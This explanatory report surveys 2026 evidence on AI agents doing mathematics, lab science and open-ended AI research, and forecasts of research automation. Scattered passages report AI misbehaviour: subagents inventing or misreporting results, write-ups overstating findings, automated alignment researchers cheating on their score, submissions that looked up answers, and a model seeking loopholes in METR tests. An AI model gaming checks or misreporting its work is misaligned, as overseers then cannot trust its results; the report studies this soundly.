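The improvements are consistent with the system building on its own earlier work, which independent attempts can't do. But they came after the proof and don't show how the system found it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he doesn't know what the harness contributed compared with the model. He had been surprised that the conjecture wasn't among the results OpenAI released in October (706 of them, according to Understanding AI), since he assumed the company had tried it. If OpenAI did try and fail, PSI may have had a better harness, a better model for this problem or better luck.

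### The Riemann hypothesis

Two weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. If the proof is correct, all the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, which supersedes August's record of 67 percent.

This was a collaboration with an expert, unlike Sumner's session. In Alpöge's account, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a similar situation in number theory. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that amazed him. He singles out one involving theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another. The proof needed a chain of them, and Claude suggested that for a sum of length *X* the chain should have length √*X*. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also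 admits having limited mastery of some of the mathematics involved, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge's own timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts with a result from OpenAI. A person kept making decisions during that time, so it can't be compared directly with the 38 hours from Sumner's second request to the final draft.

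| Result | Time | Agents | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeta zeros, August | About a day and a half, after an earlier failed session | About 60, after about 1,000 short-lived ones | Short prompts from a non-mathematician; experts checked afterwards |
| Aaronson-Ambainis, November | Proof during the third day | Several; number not public | A researcher built the system, set the problem and checked the results |
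| Riemann hypothesis, November | About six weeks | Not public | A mathematician chose the approach and worked with Claude throughout |

The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. At ten tokens a line, that is about 170 million tokens, or more than 1,300 responses of the maximum length. It passes the attempts test on length more convincingly than a long book or a browser would, because every line has to fit with the rest. But Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively, perhaps very soon. If someone finds a version that fits into one response, the original's length will no longer be evidence that the proof needed a long run.

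### Results that took less work

Other results from 2026 suggest that big teams and long runs aren't always necessary. On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been stalled for at least a decade, each with a formal proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) gives the stated cost as about $2,000 for all ten, an average of $200 each. Four agents used more than twice that amount to win a game of Minecraft. However, $200 can pay for a small team or many repeated attempts, so a cheap result doesn't necessarily come from one prompt.

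In October, Anthropic published designs for quantum circuits that Claude had produced with almost no human help. Some of them cut the resources needed by a factor of ten or more. Infobae reports that one design, for a calculation with elliptic curves, came from a single 53-hour run. This is evidence against the need for repeated runs, but a 53-hour run is still very different from a single answer.

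A newer model may matter more than long runs or agent teams. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had long wanted to finish a theorem about quantum parallel repetition. It concerns how fast two players' chance of winning falls when they share quantum entanglement and play many copies of a game at once. In 2016 he proved that the chance falls at a polynomial rate, but whether it falls exponentially remained open. Yuen recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and it made little progress. About a month later, he received OpenAI's proof. Yuen's trial wasn't a systematic test, and OpenAI may have spent far more on the problem than he did, so the difference in results could be due to the budget or the workflow as well as the model.

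None of these cases shows that a single answer was enough for a major result. E2 is still the best reason to take that possibility seriously, because it wrote out the main argument of a new theorem after half an hour of uninterrupted reasoning.

### What a proof checker adds

All these mathematical results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

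This matters most when agents search widely. Suppose a team writes 10,000 candidate proofs and only one is right. A referee who accepts 1 percent of wrong proofs will pass about 100 of them, leaving a mathematician about 101 to read. Doubling the number of wrong candidates roughly doubles the reading. If Lean checks the proofs instead, the mathematician has only one to read, however many wrong ones the team produces.

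Lean has made this possible only recently, because formal proofs used to take so much work to write. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), earlier projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. The blog also describes the "de Bruijn factor", which is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. It suggests that this factor may be very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few of that field's theorems were in Lean. Agents can now do much of this work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude wrote a complete formal proof of that theorem in about eleven days in August 2026, using only Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians had supplied the ideas decades earlier. The project is close to a real version of the 50-stage problem, since Lean can check each intermediate theorem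 before the agent relies on it.

A proof checker is less help in finding an idea, because it doesn't measure how promising an unfinished argument is. In the zeta run, Claude and Eric Easley of Anthropic wrote the Lean version only after the subagents had found the result. During the search, the agents relied on tests that took less work. In one, they applied an argument to functions that resemble the zeta function but for which the Riemann hypothesis is false. If the argument also "proved" the hypothesis for one of those functions, it had to contain a mistake. Such tests let the orchestrator discard bad ideas long before anyone could have written them in Lean.

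Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement is the one people care about. Infobae notes that human readers still had to do this for PSI's proof, and that one of PSI's theorems depends on an earlier result that nobody had formalised. An agent under pressure to succeed might look for a loophole, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. In a December 2025 discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025), one user recalls that when somebody proposed a blockchain system for verified proofs, other members quickly found many ways to cheat it.

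The groups that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, guarded against such risks when checking the Riemann proof. They confirmed that the statement was the real hypothesis and ran several independent checkers on the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument. The groups also worked from an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. The whole process took about a day. Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof, so without a checker, mathematicians might have needed years to decide whether to believe it.

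### When the checker is a laboratory

Biologists have no tool like Lean that can check results automatically. An experiment can take weeks, costs money and gives noisy results, so agents have to rank their ideas first, and people then test a few of them.

Google's AI co-scientist is built around that ranking. Gottweis and colleagues first described it in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), and *Nature* published a paper on it in May 2026. A scientist states a research goal, and some agents propose hypotheses while others review them. The system then pairs the hypotheses in simulated debates, ranks them as in a chess tournament, and has agents refine and combine the best ones for another round. The hypotheses scored higher as the system used more computing power, but the system itself awarded the scores.

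Laboratory tests are better evidence. Some drugs that the co-scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish, though experts had helped choose which suggestions to test. The system also proposed an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its explanation matched a discovery that a group at Imperial College London had not yet published. The match was less impressive than it first seemed, because the group's earlier papers already contained parts of the explanation.

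*Robin* (2025), by Ghareeb and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse, describes a system that also learns from experiments. Its agents looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested helping cells in the retina clear debris. People tested the first set of drugs in cells, then Robin analysed the data and proposed a second set. That set included ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which worked better in cells than the earlier candidates. Nobody had tested ripasudil in patients with the disease.

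The attempts test gives a different result here than in mathematics. The Riemann proof is millions of lines long, but a drug's name is one word, so the same model, asked thousands of times which existing drugs might help, could well list ripasudil. The hard part is picking it out from the other drugs on the list. Robin's first experiment pointed to a particular type of drug, so people didn't have to test thousands. That gain came from the experiment and from an agent that could use the result.

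*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025) describes a similar division of labour. Swanson and colleagues gave GPT-4o the roles of a lead scientist, several specialists and a critic, and had these agents meet to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) for binding to new variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of starting from scratch. They combined three existing programs: one suggested mutations, one predicted how the nanobody would attach to the virus, and one estimated how tightly. The human researchers set the agendas and wrote about 1 percent of the text in the discussions.

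The system produced 92 designs, which people made and tested in the laboratory. Two bound well to both the original virus and a newer variant. That is a useful result for a first round, but the programs and the four starting nanobodies may account for much of it. To measure what the meetings added, researchers would need to test a second set of 92 designs made with the same programs but following a plan that GPT-4o wrote in a single answer.

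## Can agents carry out open-ended research on their own?

Much research has no check like a proof checker, which can reject a false proof, or a laboratory test, which can rule out a useless drug. Researchers have to decide which hypothesis deserves a month of work, how much evidence is enough and when to abandon an approach, and other researchers then decide whether the result matters. Agents working alone on this kind of open-ended research have handled the engineering well but produced few good new ideas. Most of the evidence comes from research on AI itself, which agents can do entirely on computers and which AI companies would like to automate.

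### Two questions without published answers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' work as they would grade a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

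One paper was about the personas that language models take on and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has begun to receive a different kind of data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, extra credit for graphics processors and full web access. It could launch subagents, including a referee that saw only the finished paper and the review form of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

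The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and to dense writing that hid what the agents had done. But the literature reviews impressed them, and they thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents had also run hundreds of experiments with very little help. People fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for clearer prose.

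### How good first ideas became weak papers

The agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was negative. They then did the same with the next one, so they ended up with the least ambitious idea. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Instead of trying a seventh, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

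Agents can test ideas with quick experiments, but small experiments often reject good ideas. If each experiment has only a 30 percent chance of detecting a true effect, an agent that drops every hypothesis after one failure will discard about seven in ten true ones. The remedy is a bigger experiment, and the agents described in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* had money left for that. They spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected it again.

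The referee subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised, such as the use of hand-picked examples. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Part of the problem was that the referee listed its serious objections among minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They also put too much trust in the most lenient of several outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

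In the 50-stage problem, an agent that learns a stage has failed can try it again, but an agent that learns its experiment is badly designed has to think of a better one, and further reviews may not help with that. We also can't tell how good the referee was, because both papers deserved rejection and a referee that rejects everything would have got both right.

Both agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither started over with a different basic approach. Either could have given a subagent only the original question, with no record of what had failed. They often used subagents for other jobs but rarely for a fresh start. They also lost track of their instructions as the runs went on. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the best reviewing tool, which the researchers had already paid for.

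To test whether the harness was the problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, on a setting that coordinates several agents. Unlike the first agent, this system spent its money too quickly. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It used a real dataset, while the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones, but it made no new contribution either.

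Having several agents improved accuracy. Subagents invented or misreported results five times in the Opus runs, and the orchestrator caught each error before it reached the final draft. More reasoning also helped. In pilot runs with reasoning switched off, the same model skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that running the agents for more days would have made much difference.

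The order of events supports them. The ideas the experts liked came in the first hours. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. In the later days, the agent therefore ran more experiments, but on less ambitious ideas. In the zeta run, a failed attempt led to the theorem, but those agents had quick tests for bad arguments. The Opus 4.8 agents had no comparably quick way to find out whether a failed idea was worth pursuing.

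### A training method to reinvent

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI measured the agents' results instead of relying on an expert's verdict, but let the agents choose their approach. The agents had to invent a training method that worked as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. The agents' write-ups also overstated the results.

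Epoch AI compared the agents' work with a successful published method, which is a demanding comparison because people rarely publish the ideas they tried and dropped. The result therefore doesn't show how the agents compare with an ordinary few weeks of human research. Fable 5's score may also understate what the model could do, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

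Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still did not fully solve the task. Some of the earlier models' shortfall may therefore have come from trouble carrying out ideas, not only from trouble inventing them.

### 936 agents and a preprint server

The largest experiment ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints, which are papers not yet reviewed by a journal. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led the study, which *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes in detail. Thirty-five laboratories ran 936 agents, about two thirds of them on Claude models. People chose the topics and supplied the computers and budgets. They were not supposed to write code or edit papers, though the laboratories themselves reported how much they intervened (Soha, *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia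 nghiên cứu khoa học*, 2026). The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on fairly small language models, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they created.

According to Times Higher Education, each agent typically led one study from literature review to publication while exchanging criticism and code with others. The experiment was therefore closer to 936 separate runs by agents that could talk to each other than to one large team. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of posting them. The agents also published their failures, and only 22.6 percent of all studies reported that the main hypothesis had held up.

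There is less evidence that the studies built on each other, as lemmas do in a proof. Citation chains were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. So a community of agents can waste effort much as a single agent does when it settles on one approach after five hours.

### What the judges could and couldn't see

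Two Gemini models judged 202 of the agents' papers against matched human preprints from the same months. They read the full texts without the authors' names and gave marks out of 10. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports these averages:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
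| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. A good workflow may therefore have made the research more rigorous, but letting agents talk to each other was not enough to do so.

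The marks are doubtful because the judges saw only text. The researchers tried 21 set-ups for text-only AI judges, and every one failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled. The agents' high mark for matching claims to evidence is also hard to reconcile with the finding that, of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 percent treated this as proof that no effect existed. The Opus 4.8 agent made the same mistake when it concluded from a few failures that no detector could work.

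Reading and running the code was a much better check than reading only the text. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as authors, editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. An objection from such a referee is therefore very weak evidence of a hidden flaw.

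The agent that edited the journal had more success when it read the code behind three submissions, finding a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the right answers, and another replaced failed attempts with correct ones. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 percent to 64.6 percent, which was not statistically significant.

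A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. The reruns overturned a paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. They covered only points where a referee had already found fault, so they don't show how many of the agents' papers were wrong. A reader of the text alone couldn't have known which major criticisms would overturn a paper's main conclusion.

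### Did the agents have new ideas?

In alphaXiv's comparison, the agents' studies were much less original than the human papers. Times Higher Education reports that 89 percent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20 percent of the agents' studies. Maier, who gives the human figure as 90 percent, explains that the comparison covers only continual learning, the study of how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones. It included 125 of the agents' studies and 166 papers accepted by major conferences. Among the human papers, 76 percent proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11 percent of the agents' studies. Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and proposed no solution.

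Conferences favour new ideas when they choose papers, but nobody had selected the agents' studies that way. Twenty percent of the 125 studies, or 25, introduced something new, and if a conference accepted only those, the share would be 100 percent. The Gemini judges found a novelty gap of only 0.4 points out of 10 between the agents' studies and preprints, which don't have to pass conference review.

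The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but people did better in both comparisons. According to the study, the agents' choice of topics showed the same tendency. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

### When someone supplies the score

Agents do much better when someone turns the research goal into a number. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an attempt to have Claude work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured success as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

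PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak teacher's score, *C* is the score the strong model would reach at its full capability, and *S* is the score it reaches with the weak teacher. If the teacher scores 60 and the strong model could score 80, a PGR of 0.23 means a score of 64.6, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small open models. Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. They worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, including the cost of training models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the nine agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace. They shared a forum and could send their methods to a server for scoring. Each started from a different, deliberately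 vague direction, which may have kept them from converging on one idea as the alphaXiv agents did.

The human baseline was modest, since two researchers spent only a week adjusting existing methods. The agents also started from the humans' result, so they didn't have to repeat that work. But the costs were probably similar. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the two researchers' time cost $16,800 for seven days of eight hours each. A bigger budget alone therefore doesn't explain the agents' large lead, though a comparison with people can't show how much the nine agents gained from working together.

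The Decoder reports that the method's gains vanished when Anthropic tried it in production. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* puts the improvement on a production version of Claude Sonnet at half a point, too small to be statistically significant. In its discussion of AI research benchmarks, METR (2026) had similarly warned that agents may find good solutions to toy problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

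Anthropic also caught the agents cheating on the score in ways it had not anticipated. It concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. That leaves the open-ended work to people, who must choose a measure that agents can improve without exploiting its faults. Models did badly at designing evaluations in METR's November tests.

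In Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude again had measurable goals: it trained models to score better on public benchmarks for failings such as deception and flattery. The NanoGPT speedrun is also a contest to improve a measured result, and Prime Intellect reports that none of its agents' runs there produced a fundamentally new method.

### People who work with agents

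Agents can speed up research a great deal without doing all of it. Anthropic's rate of progress nearly doubled, and METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the increase. The public version of METR's assessment redacts key evidence, so outsiders can't check its reasoning. The assessment concerns people working with agents, so it doesn't conflict with the poor results of agents working alone.

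Suppose a project takes a researcher ten weeks, five of which go into writing code and running experiments. If agents take over that half completely, the researcher can finish two projects in the time one used to take, even though every idea still comes from a person. This assumes that the researcher never has to wait for the agents and that there is enough computing power for both projects. To speed up research much further, agents would have to take over some of the thinking or allow more experiments than people would have run.

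OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. Agents there complete a growing share of research tasks, but the company says people are still central to the work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that the staff responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every core idea.

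Two months later, some of the same staff said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These accounts are recollections, and people may underrate a tool's part in their own work. Still, the accounts suggest that agents began to contribute ideas in conversation with experts before they could carry out a whole project alone.

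### Few cases, informed graders and older models

Kirgis and colleagues tested only two research questions, too few to estimate a success rate. If agents could write an acceptable paper on 30 percent of such questions, they would still fail on both about half the time. Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed twelve of their coauthors, whose median forecast was also 30 percent.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) covers more cases. Nine agents each worked on open problems from 15 scientific papers, and none of the 135 submissions met the full standard. For any one agent, 15 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 18 percent. Occasional successes are therefore possible, but a rate of 30 percent is unlikely for any of these agents on such problems.

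The graders in the shadow evaluations knew that agents had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases probably can't explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6, because the referee subagent had no such stake and also kept recommending rejection, though less firmly. The requirement to hand in a paper may matter more. The agents could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results.

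Agents that chose their own question did no better on originality. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and roughly good enough for a workshop, but not for the main conference track. Nobody had checked whether these reviewers' standards matched those of human experts.

All the models Kirgis and colleagues tested now have successors. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a failure is evidence only about one model on one date, while later models usually keep the abilities that earlier ones showed. *Into the Unknown* included two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Under a looser standard that accepts 90 percent of the requirements in a group, GPT-6 Astra came close on 4 of the 15 papers, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on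 3 each, and Fable 5 on 2. A difference of one paper is too small to show that the newer models are better.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own experiment, in which they gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature, and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and proposals for laboratory experiments in a sixth. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and concluded that agents can already do much of the routine theoretical research in such fields.

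Some of those results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that failed in the rerun by Kirgis and colleagues. The rerun required an original paper good enough for a top conference, while the other study required correct and useful steps forward, which is how most research advances. Agents can also check theoretical work more easily, since they can verify a proof or a calculation.

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a much larger example, in which OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The agents proved that a smooth outside force can make solutions of the equations break down in finite time. People had stated the problem precisely long before, and Lean could check the proof.

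It is unclear how much of Gusev and Bernal Neira's own material is new. They estimate that a full review would take them months, and they released the agents' output before finishing that review.

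## How have forecasters approached the question?

Forecasters mostly ask how long a task agents will be able to finish by a certain date, how much AI will speed up research, or when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. These questions are easier to answer and check than whether long runs or teams give agents new capabilities, which forecasters rarely ask. But most forecasts give a single number for the combined effect of models, harnesses and budgets, which can all improve in the same year.

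### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest method assumes that METR's time horizon will keep doubling at a steady pace. If the horizon is *h* now and doubles every *d* months, then in *m* months it will be *h* × 2^(*m*/*d*). The choice of *d* matters enormously. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and METR's published doubling times give very different figures for the end of 2026, 13 months later:

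| Doubling time | Period METR used | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019 | 18 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 40 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | about 110 hours |

Cotra based her January median guess of 24 hours on the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20, and added a few hours because progress seemed to have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published in Planned Obsolescence, she explains why she soon thought that guess was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with more than twice the horizon. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year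 to over 100 hours.

In November, METR reportedly measured a working week, which is well above her first guess and well below her second. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the result isn't a clean test of either guess.

Other forecasters had similar trouble. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, a trader calculated that a three-month doubling time would require a horizon of about 43 hours by late November 2026, then corrected this to 85. Another comment gave a forecast of 24 to 30 hours by the end of the year. According to gentic.news, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, claimed that the best superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) did no better. In early May they expected the longest 80 percent horizon to reach three to four hours by December, but Claude Mythos reached that range about three weeks later. This account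 is second-hand, but it is consistent with the four hours shown on METR's chart.

### When a long task is really many short ones

Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will keep its meaning once it reaches several weeks. Five people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test. A month-long project is easier to divide, and people nearly always divide projects that take several years. Many long software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

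Suppose a project would take one engineer 1,000 hours, but a team of 25 could finish it in 80 hours each, including coordination. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might complete the project. By METR's usual measure, they would have finished a 1,000-hour task, even though no single agent had improved at long tasks. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large human team would need, which would make this an 80-hour task.

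Among trend forecasts, Cotra's comes closest to addressing whether teams add something new. She expects the division of labour to work surprisingly well for many software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do. But she doesn't expect it to work fully, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task, and an agent with an 80-hour horizon would probably fail at it.

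Epoch AI expects companies to use more multi-agent systems as tasks get longer, because the benefits of working in parallel will become too large to ignore. Companies could do so even if teams gain only speed and no new capabilities.

Long horizons are also ambiguous, according to METR (2026), because all the tasks behind its trend are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR says there is no right answer about which it means, because it had no tasks in which the agent and a person exchange several messages.

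### From an index score to a horizon

When METR runs out of tasks that the best models fail, forecasters can estimate the horizon from a general capability score instead. Naam describes a rule of thumb, based on the models METR had measured, that the 80 percent horizon doubles for every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this rule, a model scoring ten points higher than the one at the top of METR's chart, which has a four-hour horizon, would have a 16-hour horizon.

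The index can still rank new models after any one test has become too easy. But small errors in the rule grow quickly outside the range of the data:

| Points per doubling | Horizon of a model 10 points higher | Horizon of a model 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 hours | 128 hours |
| 5 | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| 6 | 13 hours | 40 hours |

Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is close to METR's figure of a working week, which supports the method if both figures refer to the same success rate. But forecasters have had few chances to check the method, because they mostly need it where METR has no direct measurement.

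An index also gives each model one score, so it can't show what happens when the same model runs for a week or when a hundred copies work together.

### How AI 2027 turns copies into speed

Scenario modellers do try to estimate the effect of running more copies of an AI. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about an AI company that automates its own research, along with the calculations behind it. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how much faster research would go if the company had a "superhuman AI researcher". They define this as a system that is as good as the best human researcher, works 30 times as fast, and runs as 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers.

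They get there in four steps:

1. Make every researcher 30 times as fast. Each now has only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. From informal polls, they guess that this cuts progress per hour of thought to about 22 percent of normal, and 30 × 0.22 is roughly 7.
2. Add 30 times as many researchers. This multiplies progress by 3, with a 90 percent range of 1.5 to 6.
3. Make everyone as good as the best researcher, which multiplies it by 2.5.
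4. Discount for lack of diversity, because the copies share the same blind spots. The factor is somewhere between about 0.25 and 0.95.

The first three factors multiply to about 52, and the discount roughly halves that to give an overall speed-up of 26 times. The 90 percent range is 8 to 139 times.

Thirty times the workforce makes research only three times as fast, so each doubling of the workforce adds about 25 percent. If the similarity between AI copies halves that speed, 30 times as many copies make research only about 1.5 times as fast. Making each researcher faster speeds up research more than twice as much as adding researchers, since a faster researcher can speed up steps that depend on each other and a bigger team often can't. In the experiments on teams, too, the biggest gains came on work that splits into independent parts.

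None of this has been measured for AI agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the factor of 3 by brainstorming what extra researchers could do, such as watching experiments as they run and stopping the unpromising ones early. They call the diversity discount a wild guess. In the alphaXiv experiment, agents clustered around an early leader, which is a reason to take the discount seriously but doesn't show how large it should be.

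Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried two other methods. One multiplied separate estimates for each way in which the researchers could help, and gave a speed-up of 417, which they rejected as too high. The other started from a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who imagined 30 copies of every colleague working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of overall progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the present pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get software progress alone, then multiplied by 2.5 to account for better researchers, which gave 24. They were surprised that this was so close to their earlier estimate, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5.

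Epoch AI has published a proposal to treat the ability to divide and recombine work as a separate input to technological progress. A project can use only as much research effort as its organisation can absorb, and technologies such as Anthropic's agent teams raise this limit. If a project can absorb the work of only 100 agents, another 100 add nothing until somebody finds a better way to coordinate them. On this view, better harnesses could increase the factor of 3.

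### Bottlenecks and moving dates

Before the superhuman researcher, the scenario has a "superhuman coder", which takes over programming but not the choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it makes coding about 100 times as fast, and that research as a whole then goes about five times as fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, as the title of one critique puts it, questions whether even that is plausible. Amdahl's law gives the most that a process can gain when only part of it speeds up. If AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, the speed-up is

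1 / (1 − *f*)

A fivefold gain requires automating 80 percent of the work, and a gain of 25 requires 96 percent.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes this limit. It assumes that AI systems will approach full automation but never reach it, and that automated work can't substitute for the remaining work. At the 99 percent automation it still predicts for about 2032, the formula alone would allow a hundredfold gain from labour, though the model also makes progress depend on computing power. METR's researcher spent about 15 hours on the model and warns that the parameters and some of the assumptions could change.

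The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates several times. Its newer model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for an "automated coder" that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It also allows for slower growth in computing power, for AI speeding up its own development, and for horizon doublings that get easier as horizons lengthen. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from assuming a smaller speedup from early automation, partly because the old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

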